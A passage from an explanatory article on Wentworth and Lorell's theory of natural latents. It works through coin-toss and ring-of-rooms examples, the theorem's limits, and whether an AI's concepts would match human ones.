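The result still holds approximately when these conditions are slightly violated. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias would then leave at most about 0.12 bits.

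Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents in systems where some feature of the state persists while everything else becomes random. The ring has such a feature when the trolley carries the agent at random. Each step takes the agent between an even-numbered room and an odd-numbered one, so an agent that starts in an even room is in an even room after every even number of steps. Any long stretch of camera readings reveals this pattern, because the red door is in an odd room. Apart from this pattern, two long stretches separated by a long gap are almost independent. An agent that values the even rooms can therefore expect to find what it values in any other model that accounts for the readings, but an agent that values only room 0 has no such guarantee.

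The contents of the sealed box are not a natural latent either, since no observable reveals them. The conditions for an exact natural latent are hard to meet, and most useful natural latents are approximate.

Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem isn't always robust when the two models disagree slightly about the observables, although a related version is. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose old model has just made a wrong prediction. The agent would have to find observables on which the two models still agree.

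In their yearly update *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell write that natural latents help determine which variables belong in a high-level model, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, but are little help with how to represent those variables or what laws relate them. One reader objected that many of the concepts people care about most, such as love and humour, may depend on how human minds work, so an AI built differently might predict the world very well without them.
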